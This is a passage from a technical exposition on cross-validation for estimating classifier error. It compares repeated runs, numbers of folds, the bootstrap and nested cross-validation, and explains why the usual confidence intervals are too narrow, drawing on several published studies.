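| Naive Bayes, chess endgame | 92.5% (88.9–96.2%) | 90.9% (89.6–92.2%) | 90.5% (89.8–91.3%) | 85.6% |

For the census records, the estimate hardly moved, and the interval shrank until it no longer contained the true accuracy. For the chess endgame, even the first interval did not contain the true accuracy, and the estimate was still about 5 points too high after 30 runs.

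At each sample size, valid 95% intervals should contain the true accuracy for about 17 of the 18 combinations of learner and dataset. The next table shows how many did. It also gives two averages calculated from the published results. The half-width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, and the typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the true accuracy.

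| Cases | Runs | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average half-width | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 14 of 18 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 5 of 18 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 30 | 2 of 18 | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15 of 18 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 of 18 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 5 of 18 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |

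Between one run and 30, the intervals became more than five times narrower, but the errors shrank by about a quarter at 200 cases and not at all at 1,000. If the interval keeps narrowing around an estimate that no longer changes, it will eventually exclude the true value unless the estimate is exactly right.

For the samples of 200, the typical error fell by a point over the first ten runs. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel's conclusion that reducing the variance by repetition is in many cases a waste of computing time is therefore a little too strong for these samples. Much of the gain came from one combination, C4.5 on images of handwritten digits, where the single run was 12 points too low and the average of ten runs was 7 points too low. Large split noise is plausible there because decision trees can change a lot when a few training cases change. The next 20 runs brought almost no further improvement.

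### How much of the error was pessimistic bias?

Repetition cannot correct the pessimistic bias from smaller training sets either. At 200 cases and 30 runs, 16 of the 18 intervals missed the true accuracy. Thirteen were too low and three were too high. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel attribute this imbalance to pessimistic bias, which could in principle explain the misses even if chance variation in the sample played no part.

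Bias seems to have been the smaller part of the problem. At 200 cases, the 30-run estimates were on average 1.8 points below the true accuracy. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180 of the 200 cases, so the bias should equal the accuracy gained by going from 180 training cases to 200. The classifiers' true accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points between samples of 200 and 1,000. If accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, going from 180 to 200 adds about 0.4 points. Learning curves are usually steeper at small sample sizes, so the real gain may be higher, perhaps half a point or a little more. The rest of the average shortfall could easily be chance, because there were only nine datasets and the individual estimates were off by several points in both directions.

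A cruder check treats the whole average shortfall as bias, whatever its cause, and removes it by adding 1.8 points to every 30-run estimate. Even then, only five of the 18 intervals would contain the true accuracy, and the corrected estimates would be scattered around the true values with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The binomial formula for 200 independent test cases gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points at these accuracies. After 30 runs and 6,000 tests, the estimates were therefore about as imprecise as if each classifier had been tested once on 200 new cases.

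The chess endgame results support the same conclusion. Pessimistic bias makes accuracy estimates too low, but both learners' estimates were too high on this dataset, by about 3 points for C4.5 and 5 for naive Bayes. On the census records, both were too low by 4 to 5 points. If both learners were given the same samples, as seems likely, the simplest explanation is that the chess sample was easier to classify than its population and the census sample was harder.

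Vanwinckelen and Blockeel describe the difference between a dataset's long-run average and the expected accuracy at the smaller training size as a second bias, caused by using a single dataset. For any one dataset it behaves like a bias, because it is the same in every run. Over many datasets it averages zero, since some samples are too easy and others too hard, and its variance is the sampling variance. Training on more of the data in each fold reduces the pessimistic bias, but substantially reducing the sampling variance requires more cases or outside information about the population.

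They also considered centring the wider intervals from a single run on the 30-run averages. With 200 cases, these intervals contain the true accuracy in 15 of the 18 combinations, one more than the single runs' own intervals.

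## How much do more runs, other fold counts or the bootstrap help?

In the experiments described so far, repeating cross-validation brought small benefits. Eve and colleagues are more positive about repetition and advise researchers to split their data many times. The results are compatible because the studies measured the benefit of repetition from different starting points.

### A test set that seems to grow

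Eve and colleagues use Monte Carlo cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on a random 80% of the cases and tests it on the other 20%. They calculate how many test cases a single hold-out would need to be as precise as the average over S splits. The sample gain is that number divided by the number of cases tested in each split. For example, if each split tests 100 cases and the average over 20 splits is as precise as one hold-out with 500 test cases, the sample gain is 5.

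"Precise" here refers only to how little the difference between a model's error on the test cases and its true error varies. The researchers measure each trained model's true error on a very large separate set of cases. The sample gain compares the variances of these differences, so it ignores variation in how good the models are.

In their main simulation, each dataset had five normally distributed inputs and an outcome that was an exact linear function of them. Each split trained on 1,000 cases and tested on 250, and the researchers used 1,000 datasets. They tried four learners:

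- ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients;
- extra-trees, which averages many randomised decision trees;
- a small neural network;
- random features, which is ridge regression on 50 randomly generated transformations of the inputs.

The last two draw new random numbers every time they train. The sample gains, measured on squared error, were as follows:

| Random splits | Ridge regression | Extra-trees | Neural network | Random features |
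|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 14.8 |

The researchers also trained image networks on 400 cases to find tumour tissue in microscope images, and language models on 1,000 reviews to predict their star ratings. After 20 splits the gains were between 6.1 and 11.1. These figures are less certain because each rests on only 50 datasets. The 95% interval for the highest gain is 7.9 to 16.7, and the researchers' checks suggest that estimates from 50 datasets are typically 3–14% too high.

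In the simulation, the gains were much smaller when there were very few labelled cases. With 5 or 10 training cases, 20 splits gave gains of only 2.2 to 4.0.

### Why the gain levels off

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, give the variance of an average over S random splits:

variance = σ²/S + ((S − 1)/S) × τ.

Here σ² is the variance of the estimate from one split, and τ is the covariance between the estimates from two splits of the same dataset. The formula is the sum of S variances and S(S − 1) covariances, divided by S². As S grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches τ. For ordinary error estimates, τ is the sampling variance at that training size, which is also the lower limit on the variance of repeated K-fold cross-validation.

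To get a rough value for τ, Nadeau and Bengio pretend that a model's error on a case depends only on the case and not on the training set. Let v be the variance of that error across cases, and let t be the share of the n cases that each split tests. The estimate from one split then has variance σ² = v/(tn). Two random test sets share t²n cases on average, and only those cases make the two estimates vary together. This gives τ = v/n, which is t times σ². The floor is therefore the variance from testing each of the n cases once.

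Eve and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the sample gain and arrive at

gain ≈ S/(1 + (S − 1)ω).

If errors depend only on the cases, ω equals t, which is 0.2 in their experiments. The formula then gives gains of 2.8, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.9 for 5, 10, 20 and 200 splits, almost exactly the gains they measured for ridge regression. As the number of splits grows, the gain approaches 1/0.2, or 5. The dataset has 1,250 cases and the hold-out tests 250 of them, so a gain of 5 means the analyst has used every case for testing. Ridge regression needs about 200 random splits to get close to this gain, while one run of 5-fold cross-validation tests every case with only five trainings.

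Gains above 5 are possible when models trained on different splits make different mistakes. Suppose 30% of the networks an analyst might train would mislabel a particular image. A single network has an error of 0 or 1 on that image, while the average error over many networks is near 0.3. Averaging removes the variation between individual networks but leaves the variation that comes from having drawn easy or hard images.

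To allow for this, Eve and colleagues define ω as t times the correlation between the errors that two models make on a case both tested. For the neural network in the simulation, ω was about 0.065, which implies a limit of about 15. It also implies a gain of about 9 after 20 splits, but the measured gain was 6.8. The formula omits the additional dependence that arises because a case tested in one split helps train the models in other splits. With only 5 or 10 training cases, each one has a large influence on the models, which largely explains why the gains were so low.

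### What repetition adds to one complete run

Most people who consider repeating cross-validation have already done one complete K-fold run, so a single hold-out is too weak a baseline for them. In the small-sample simulations, going from 5 to 20 random splits multiplied the gain over a single hold-out by 1.1 to 2.0. For a fixed classifier, the formula predicts a factor of 1.5 for the same step, because five random splits leave about a third of the cases untested. A complete K-fold run already tests every case, so repeating it cannot produce this kind of gain.

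Eve and colleagues ran one experiment that allows a direct comparison. They used 5-fold cross-validation on sets of 300 tumour images, and measured the sample gain relative to a hold-out of 60 images:

| Network | One run (5 trainings) | Four runs (20 trainings) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| WideResNet101 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The three extra runs barely changed the gain for the first network and nearly doubled it for the other two. All the intervals are wide, and for each network the one-run and four-run intervals overlap. For WideResNet101, they are 3.5–7.4 with one run and 6.3–12.7 with four.

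Suppose the networks are right 80% of the time. The accuracy estimate from a hold-out of 60 images then has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. One run of cross-validation, with a gain of 5, reduces this by 2.9 points to 2.3. Three more runs raise the gain to 8.5 but reduce the standard deviation by only another 0.5 points, to 1.8.

Even that half point overstates the improvement if the target is the learner's expected error, because the sample gain leaves out variation in the quality of the trained models. Suppose this variation adds an independent standard deviation of 2 points that averaging does not remove. The total standard deviations for a hold-out, one run and four runs are then 5.5, 3.1 and 2.7 points, and the sample gain from four runs falls from 8.5 to 4.3. The 2 points are invented, but the omission matters. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between splits was typically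 10 to 1,000 times larger before they subtracted the models' true errors. In the simulations, part of that gap probably arose because each dataset had newly drawn coefficients, which made some prediction problems harder than others.

Repetition also helps rank learners. With 400 training images, 20 splits ranked two networks correctly in 70–100% of datasets, depending on the pair, compared with 46–78% for a single split. With 24 training images, the figures were 56–74% and 38–50%. The baseline is again a single hold-out, so these results don't show how much of the improvement one complete run of cross-validation would have given.

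Retraining on one fixed split with new random numbers helps much less than using new splits. In simulations with 100 training cases, training 20 times on one fixed split gave gains of 1.0 for ridge regression and extra-trees, 2.1 for the neural network and 2.3 for random features. Using 20 new splits took the same amount of computation and gave gains of 3.9 for ridge regression, 3.8 for extra-trees, 6.7 for the neural network and 9.3 for random features.

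An analyst can estimate ω after three splits by checking how strongly the models' errors agree on cases that appear in more than one model's test set. A high value means more splits will add little. Among 12,150 simulated runs, none of those in the top third for ω reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. A low value is less informative, since only about a third of the runs in the bottom third reached a gain of 7. With fewer than about 20 labelled cases, too few are tested more than once for the estimate to be reliable.

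### When the partition matters most

Split noise is largest for learners whose predictions change a lot when a few training cases change. In the simulations by Eve and colleagues, nearly all the gains of 10 or more after 20 splits came from single decision trees or from models with deliberately added random noise. Tuning can also increase split noise, because different training sets lead to different settings. Tuning the neural network by grid search inside each training set raised its gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, but the same search made little difference for extra-trees.

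Repeated splits also help more when the networks have barely learned anything. With only 24 training images, 20 splits gave gains of about 8 to 20 on the tumour data, far above those in the simulation with similar numbers of cases. Networks trained on so few images agree on little, so averaging over them removes a lot of noise and makes the estimate steadier, but that estimate describes a collection of poor classifiers.

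One large network, ViT-B/16, often made nearly the same prediction for every image, even with 400 training images. Its accuracy in a split therefore depended on how many tumour images were in the test set. Stratifying the splits, so that every test set had the same mix of classes, halved the variance of its single-split accuracy. Stratifying made little difference for the networks that had learned to tell the classes apart.

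The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has a source of split noise that the error rate lacks. It is computed from pairs of cases, one from each class, and K-fold cross-validation normally uses only pairs within the same fold. In the example with 20 patients, 12 recovered and 8 relapsed, which makes 96 pairs. Four stratified folds each contain three recovered and two relapsed patients, or six pairs. One run therefore uses 24 of the 96 pairs, and reshuffling selects a different 24.

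O'Connell and Speiser show that this extra noise grows in proportion to K − 1 and is larger when one class is rare. More folds bring the training size closer to n but leave fewer pairs to compare, so an intermediate number of folds can be best. In their simulations, 5-fold cross-validation estimated the AUC with less variance than 10-fold at 250, 500 and 1,000 cases. Leave-one-out cannot compute the AUC this way, because a fold with one patient contains no pairs.

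Another option is to divide each class into K folds separately and hold out each combination of one fold from each class in turn. With four folds per class, this would take 16 trainings for the 20 patients and compare each of the 96 pairs exactly once. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, to the accuracy of their approximation, this never has a higher variance than the same number of ordinary stratified runs with the same K. However, each run requires K times as many trainings.

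### Does leave-one-out have the highest variance or the lowest?

A common argument holds that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets are nearly identical. The classifiers are then nearly identical too, so their mistakes are correlated, and averaging correlated results removes little noise. On this view, using 5 or 10 folds is a compromise between the low bias of leave-one-out and the lower variance of fewer folds.

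O'Connell and Speiser reject this argument for most learners. They show that although overlapping training sets make the test results vary together, the total effect is the same for any number of folds, as long as the cases' separate contributions dominate the estimate. Each case has the same weight in testing and in training whatever K is, so K affects the variance mainly through the training size and the noise from random splitting, which leave-one-out lacks.

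The learner that always predicts the training mean shows how little K can matter. The earlier derivation for this learner gives the variance of a single run for any number of equal folds:

variance = (2σ⁴/n²) × [n − K + K⁴/(K − 1)³].

With 50 cases, this variance is 0.0438σ⁴ for 5 folds and 0.0425σ⁴ for leave-one-out, a difference of 3%. Leave-one-out trains 50 models, as many as ten runs of 5-fold cross-validation, which have a variance of 0.0430σ⁴. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, under some further conditions, one run with as many folds as possible is the best use of a fixed number of trainings. The main one is that the sampling variance does not rise with the training size. They expect well-behaved learners to meet this condition but also construct exceptions.

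Nachum and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2025. They proved that, for any K and any learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training cases, the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true error is at least of order √K/n for some population. The same quantity is at most 1/(4n) for a fixed classifier tested on n independent cases, so by this standard more folds make the worst case worse. They also constructed a learner whose worst case is of order K/n, which is no better, apart from a constant factor, than testing on a single held-out fold of n/K cases.

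The proof of the first bound uses a population in which every case has the same measurements and the labels are coin flips. A learner that minimises its training mistakes then behaves like the earlier learner that always predicts the more common label in its training set. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, work out the error of cross-validation for this majority-vote learner exactly. The true error is always 50%, and the mean squared error of the estimate is

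1/(4n) + ((K − 1)/K) × c,

where c is the covariance between the error rates of two folds. They give c as a sum of products of binomial coefficients, which makes it easy to calculate for small samples. The next table does so for 50 cases and sets the results beside those for the training mean.

| Folds (n = 50) | Training mean: standard deviation | Majority vote: root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
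| 2 | 0.226σ² | 9.1 points |
| 5 | 0.209σ² | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 0.207σ² | 11.2 points |
| 25 | 0.206σ² | 13.7 points |
| 50 (leave-one-out) | 0.206σ² | 18.2 points |

Using more folds improves the estimate slightly in the first column and makes it much worse in the second. For comparison, 50 independent test cases would give 7.1 points in the second column. Two folds are the best choice for this learner in large samples, but even with two folds the mean squared error is about 1.64 times that of an independent test set of size n.

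Exact ties are uncommon, but they account for 85% of the mean squared error under leave-one-out because they push the estimate to 100%, as in the earlier example. If the split is 26 to 24, the learner predicts the more common label whichever patient is left out, and the estimate is 48%. Changing one patient's label can therefore move the estimate by 52 points. A tie in the whole dataset matters less with fewer folds, because removing 10 or 25 patients at once usually leaves some folds in which the learner does well.

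This learner violates the assumptions behind O'Connell and Speiser's result. Their argument assumes that the separate contributions of individual cases dominate the variance, and here those contributions are zero. One patient's label does not help predict whether the classifier will get that patient wrong, since the learner is equally likely to predict either label. It does not help predict how good the classifiers are either, since they all have an error of 50%. All the variance comes from the joint effects of many patients, in particular from whether their labels happen to balance.

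The worst case also depends on the classes being nearly balanced. If 60% of the population has one label, an exact tie occurs in 4% of samples of 50, and at 70% it occurs in about 0.1%. Nachum and colleagues prove that a bad population exists for each learner, but a researcher's own population need not resemble it. The danger is greatest when the measurements carry little information and the classes are nearly balanced, which is fairly common in exploratory studies with small samples.

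Nachum and colleagues also describe a learner that needs as many folds as possible. Each case has d yes-or-no measurements, and the correct label depends on whether a certain subset of them contains an odd or even number of yeses. The learner picks at random from all the rules of this kind that fit its training cases. A wrong rule mislabels exactly half the population, so the true error is either 0 or 50%.

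Suppose there are 20 measurements and 25 cases. The final classifier is almost always the correct rule, and its expected error is about 0.8%. Leave-one-out trains on 24 cases and gives an average estimate of about 1.5%. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 20 cases, often too few to identify the rule, and gives an average estimate of about 19%. The 5-fold estimate is biased, and repeating it any number of times would not correct that.

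For ordinary classifiers, the difference between fold counts is usually much smaller than in these constructions. The simulations of Ounpraseuth and colleagues, which used quadratic discriminant analysis, allow a rough check. With the split noise added back as before, the standard deviation of the estimate's difference from the true error was within about 0.1 points for a single 10-fold run and leave-one-out in all five settings. With five measurements and 50 cases, for example, it was 8.4 points for one 10-fold run and 8.3 for leave-one-out. Five runs of 10-fold cross-validation take the same 50 trainings as leave-one-out and would have reduced it to about 7.8. Repeated 10-fold was therefore a better use of the computing for this rather unstable learner, but only by about half a point.

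### The bootstrap

The majority-vote learner shows how Efron's bootstrap smooths out the jumps in leave-one-out estimates.

Leave-one-out estimates an error of 100% on the sample with 25 patients of each label. When the bootstrap leaves out a patient, it draws 50 times from the other 49, of whom 24 share that patient's label and 25 do not. Because the draws vary, the opposite label is the majority only about 56% of the time if ties are broken at random, so the bootstrap estimates an error of about 56%. The same calculation gives about 55% for a sample split 26 to 24, so the estimates for the two samples differ by about one point, compared with 52 points under leave-one-out.

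The smoothed estimate is usually biased upward, because each training set contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Efron's .632 rule offsets the bias by giving the training error a weight of 0.368, but it overcorrects when a learner fits its training cases too closely. For the nearest-neighbour rule with coin-flip labels, the training error is 0% and the error on left-out cases is 50%, so the .632 rule gives 31.6%, about 18 points too low.

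Efron and Tibshirani designed the .632+ rule for this problem. It gives more weight to the left-out cases when the learner overfits, and measures overfitting by

R = (left-out error − training error)/(no-information error − training error).

The no-information error is the error the classifier would have if the labels were unrelated to the measurements. The analyst estimates it by comparing every prediction with every label in the dataset. The weight on the left-out error is 0.632/(1 − 0.368R), and the remaining weight goes to the training error. With no overfitting, R is 0 and the weight is 0.632, as before. In the nearest-neighbour example, R is 1, so the weight is 1 and the estimate is the correct 50%.

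In a less extreme case, suppose the training error is 10%, the left-out error 30% and the no-information error 50%. Then R is 0.5 and the weight on the left-out error is 0.77. The .632+ estimate is 25.5%, compared with 22.6% for the .632 rule. Which is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the learner improves with more data, which neither formula measures.

Like Monte Carlo cross-validation, the bootstrap tests some cases more often than others, which adds split noise. According to O'Connell and Speiser's theory, for a fixed classifier the bootstrap estimate has about 17% more variance than K-fold cross-validation with 10 resamples and 3% more with 50. The extra variance disappears with enough resamples.

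The bootstrap does not remove the sampling variance. If a classifier was fixed before the data were seen, its training error is the share of the n cases it mislabels, and its average error on left-out cases, over many resamples, is the same share. The .632 and .632+ rules take weighted averages of these two errors, so they and the bootstrap return exactly what one run of K-fold cross-validation returns. The bootstrap can smooth out a learner's instability, but it cannot add evidence about the error rate to a sample of 50 cases.

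For learners that respond to their training data, the bootstrap's lower variance can be worth having if its bias is small. Suppose cross-validation has a standard deviation of 8 points and negligible bias, while a bootstrap estimate has a standard deviation of 7 points. The bootstrap is then more accurate if its bias is below about 3.9 points. These figures are invented, but the microarray comparisons showed the same trade-off. A researcher with one small dataset cannot measure the bias, so they have to choose between the methods using simulations with similar learners and data.

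## Can the uncertainty be measured from a single dataset?

A researcher with one small dataset has to compute any error bar from that dataset, and the usual error bar is too narrow for most learning algorithms. No formula that uses a single run of cross-validation can correct it exactly in every situation. Several methods do better in practice, but they usually need more computing or estimate a different quantity.

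### Why the usual error bar is too narrow

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the n individual errors, each 0 or 1, divided by √n. In the example with 20 patients and five mistakes, this gives 9.9 percentage points. Some analysts instead divide the standard deviation of the K fold error rates by √K, which gives 7.9 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the first standard error gives an interval from about 9% to 41%.

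Both formulas would be right if the errors were independent, but cross-validation errors are usually slightly correlated because the training sets overlap and each patient is used for both training and testing. The same classifier also labels every patient in a fold, so if its training patients were unrepresentative, it is more likely to mislabel each of them.

Let σ² be the variance of a single error over datasets, and c the average covariance between the errors of two different cases. The earlier formula for correlated errors then gives the estimate a variance of σ²/n + c(n − 1)/n. The square of the usual standard error is on average only (σ² − c)/n, because a shift that affects all cases alike does not add to the spread among them. It therefore falls short of the true variance by exactly c on average. For a classifier fixed in advance, c is zero and the usual error bar is right.

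### Three covariances and four equations

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, asked whether some cleverer formula could recover the missing part from the errors of a single run. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the learner ignores the order of its training cases. With K folds of m cases each, only three quantities then matter:

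- σ², the variance of a single error;
- ω, the covariance between the errors of two cases in the same fold, which arises because one classifier labels both;
- γ, the covariance between the errors of two cases in different folds, which arises because the training sets overlap and each case helps to train the classifier that labels the other.

The variance of an average of n errors is the sum of all n² covariances divided by n². Here n of them equal σ², n(m − 1) equal ω and n(n − m) equal γ, so

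variance = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) × ω + ((n − m)/n) × γ.

With 100 cases and ten folds, the variance of the estimate is 0.01σ² + 0.09ω + 0.90γ. There are so many pairs of cases in different folds that a γ of only σ²/100 contributes almost as much as σ² does. The square of an error bar based on the spread of the fold error rates is too small by exactly γ on average.

The proof that no formula works for every population has four steps:

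1. The formula has to turn the errors of one run into a number whose average over datasets equals the variance above. The variance contains only second moments, and Bengio and Grandvalet show that only products of two errors can help to match it.
2. There are three kinds of product: an error times itself, two errors from the same fold, and two errors from different folds. If μ is the average error, these products average σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ².
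3. Suppose the formula gives the three kinds total weights of a, b and c. To match the variance, it needs a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n.
4. The variance contains no μ², so the formula also needs a + b + c = 0. But the three weights in step 3 add up to 1.

No set of weights satisfies all four equations. For classifiers, σ² equals μ(1 − μ), which changes the equations slightly, but still no weights on these products satisfy them.

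The obstacle is μ², because subtracting it without bias requires two independent errors, whose product averages exactly μ², and one run contains no such pair. With several separate datasets, each with its own training and test cases, errors from different datasets would be independent, γ would be zero and an unbiased formula would exist. Two-fold cross-validation does not provide independent errors, even though its two training sets have no cases in common, because each one is the test set for the other. Leave-one-out has no pairs within a fold, so ω drops out, but the remaining equations still have no solution.

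Bengio and Grandvalet also explain the result by counting the observations available for each part of the variation. The differences between cases within folds provide n − K observations, and the differences between folds provide K − 1. The overall average, whose variance the analyst wants, provides only one. If an unlucky sample makes every fold's error rate 5 points too high, the differences between folds stay the same, so the analyst cannot detect the shift from the data.

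They point out that repeating K-fold cross-validation on new partitions does not solve this problem, because the new runs reuse the same cases and are not independent.

The theorem rules out only unbiased formulas, so a slightly biased one might still work well enough. However, no formula has a small bias for every learner and population, because ω can lie anywhere between 0 and σ² and γ can be nearly as large as σ². Fixing this requires either assumptions about the learner or training it on more subsets of the data than one run uses.

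### How large the shortfall is

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three terms by simulating 10-fold cross-validation of least-squares regression. The regression had 30 inputs, which explained about three-quarters of the variation in the outcome. γ contributed a large part of the variance of the cross-validation estimate in small samples, but nearly all of it came from σ² in large samples, because every training set produced almost the same model.

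They then made 5% of the cases outliers, with inputs and noise that had 100 times the usual variance. The γ term was then about as large as the σ² term, even with 600 training cases, or 20 for each coefficient. Outliers make the fitted model depend heavily on which cases are in the training set. An error bar that ignores the covariances can then leave out about as much variance as it includes.

Bates and colleagues give an example closer to the microarray studies. They simulated 90 cases with 1,000 measurements each, of which only four were related to the label. The best possible classifier had an error rate of 20%. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The usual 90% confidence intervals missed the error rate 31% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

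The variance estimate behind these intervals was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. This is enough to explain the miss rate, because intervals that should have extended 1.645 standard deviations on each side extended only about 1.01, and a normally distributed estimate falls further than that from its mean 31% of the time. By the formula for the shortfall, an average correlation of only 0.018 between two cases' errors would produce this factor.

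The intervals fail less badly in easier settings. With 100 cases, 20 measurements and ordinary logistic regression, they missed 14% of the time when the best possible error rate was about 23%, and 18% of the time when it was 33%. For least-squares regression with 20 inputs, coverage was poor until the sample reached about 400 cases. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to do better when there are many cases per measurement and when the learner is strongly regularized.

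### Corrections based on repeated splits

Thomas Dietterich's 1998 test, known as the 5×2 test, compares two learners. The analyst splits the dataset in half, trains both learners on one half and records the difference between their error rates on the other half. Then the halves swap roles. Doing this for five random splits gives ten differences. The test uses the gap between the two differences within each split as a measure of noise. It divides the very first difference by

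√(sum of the five squared gaps / 10)

and compares the result with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the usual reference when an estimate of noise rests on five observations.

Training on two separate halves of the data avoids overlapping training sets, which removes one source of covariance. But the test then applies to classifiers trained on n/2 cases. With 50 patients, a researcher would learn which method does better when trained on 25, and the answer may differ with 50.

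Nadeau and Bengio also objected that the choice of five splits looks arbitrary, and that the first difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio would not follow the t distribution even if all ten differences were independent and normal. In their simulations, the test's false-alarm rate was usually close to the intended rate but sometimes well above it. Among tests with similar false-alarm rates, it was the least likely to detect a real difference.

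Their own correction applies to Monte Carlo cross-validation, which averages the error estimates from S random splits. The variance s² of these estimates only measures how much they differ between splits of the same dataset. Nadeau and Bengio show that an interval that uses s²/S as the variance of the average estimate is an interval for the average over all possible splits of this dataset, which is of little use to anyone who wants to know about new cases.

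If the estimates from two splits have a correlation of ρ, the right multiplier for s² is 1/S + ρ/(1 − ρ). One dataset cannot reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio fall back on their rough assumption that errors depend only on the cases, which makes ρ equal to the share of cases in each test set. The corrected variance is

(1/S + test cases / training cases) × s².

The table shows the effect when each split tests a tenth of the cases:

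| Splits | Usual multiplier | Corrected multiplier | Corrected standard error / usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.311 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.178 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 3.5 |

The usual multiplier shrinks towards zero as the splits accumulate, but the corrected one never falls below 1/9.

The correction targets the expected error at the size of the training sets. Its weakness is that it assumes the same ρ for every learner. In simulations with 200 cases, Nadeau and Bengio found that ρ was about 0.08 to 0.11 for a linear classifier, close to the assumed 0.10, but about 0.14 to 0.19 for a regression tree. If ρ is 0.16 and there are 15 splits, the corrected standard error is about 17% too small. They expected the correction to be too small for unstable learners, such as trees and nearest-neighbour rules with few neighbours.

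They also proposed a deliberately cautious method. The analyst splits the dataset into two halves, runs a full Monte Carlo cross-validation inside each one, and compares the two estimates. The halves share no cases, so the estimates are independent, and half of their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation estimate from n/2 cases. Averaging over about ten splits makes this variance estimate more stable. If the variance is proportional to 1/n, it is twice as large for n/2 cases as for n, so the intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as necessary. Bates and colleagues describe this kind of method as typically much too conservative.

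### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues proposed a method called nested cross-validation. The same name often refers to tuning a learner afresh inside every training set, but here the extra layer measures how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the truth. It works as follows:

1. Set one of the K folds aside and run cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds. This gives an inner estimate.
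2. Train the learner on all K − 1 folds and test the classifier on the fold set aside. This gives an outer error rate.
3. Square the difference between the inner estimate and the outer error rate.
4. Subtract the variance that the outer error rate has because the fold is small. This is the variance of the errors in the fold divided by the number of cases in it.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random partitions, and average the results.

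The fold set aside is not used in the inner estimate, so its errors are independent draws given the classifier. On average, the squared difference in step 3 therefore equals the squared deviation of the inner estimate from the classifier's true error plus the variance of the outer error rate. Step 4 removes that variance, leaving an unbiased estimate of the mean squared deviation between a cross-validation estimate and the true error.

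This does not contradict the theorem of Bengio and Grandvalet, which concerns the errors of a single run, because nested cross-validation trains on additional subsets. Its result is unbiased only for a dataset with one fold fewer, so the analyst multiplies it by (K − 1)/K to adjust for the full sample. The same computations can also be used to estimate and remove the pessimistic bias.

The method's intervals are meant to cover the true error of the final classifier. Bates and colleagues chose this target because the calculation works for it, although they had shown that cross-validation estimates the expected error more accurately. They checked the intervals against both targets, and the miss rates were similar.

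The next table shows how often the intervals missed the true error when the intended rate was 10%. The simulated data are like those in the example with 90 cases. The crop data are radar and optical measurements of corn and oat fields. The crime data are records of American communities, and the learner predicts each community's crime rate. For the real data, the researchers drew many small samples and used the remaining cases to measure the true error. The hold-out interval comes from a single test on a fifth of the cases.

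| Data | Cases | Usual interval | Nested cross-validation | .632 bootstrap | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 1,000 measurements | 90 | 30% | 14% | 7% | 16% |
| Crops | 50 | 15% | 7% | 7% | 35% |
| Crops | 100 | 12% | 9% | 9% | 19% |
| Crime rates | 50 | 24% | 14% | 9% | 34% |
| Crime rates | 100 | 17% | 9% | 9% | 25% |

Nested cross-validation brought the miss rate close to 10% in most settings, but not for the simulated data or the smaller crime samples. In a simulated regression problem with 50 cases and 500 inputs, its intervals missed 12% of the time, compared with 22% for the usual interval. However, they missed on one side 9% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

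A hold-out avoids the problem of shared training data, but ten test cases are too few for the usual interval formulas. At an error rate of about 10.6%, as in the crop data, a classifier makes no mistakes on ten test cases about a third of the time. The researchers' formula then puts the upper end of the interval at 6.6%, so the interval misses the true error rate. These tests alone would account for nearly all of the 35% miss rate.

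Better coverage requires wider intervals. In the simulated data with 90 cases, the classifier's error rate averaged about 41%, and the usual interval extended about 9 percentage points to either side. Nested cross-validation widened it by a factor of about 1.5, to about 13 points. A typical interval would run from 28% to 54%, which includes the 50% error rate of coin flipping.

The method also takes far more computing. Bates and colleagues used 200 random partitions, so they had to train about 1,000 times as many models as in ordinary cross-validation. This took about 10 seconds for the penalized logistic regression, but it would be impractical for a large neural network.

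The estimated interval width is noisy even after 200 partitions. With 90 cases, each outer fold has nine, and the variance of its error rate is about 0.027. The method estimates a mean squared deviation of only about 0.008 by subtracting 0.027 from roughly 0.035, so the estimate can be negative. Bates and colleagues therefore keep the standard error between the usual one and √K times that. They proved that the estimate of the mean squared deviation is unbiased, but the evidence that the intervals have the right coverage comes from experiments.

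### Intervals for stable learners

Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for large samples and stable learners, a simple confidence interval has the right coverage for the K-fold test error, which is the average error of the K classifiers trained in the run. A learner is stable if replacing one training case barely changes its loss on a new case.

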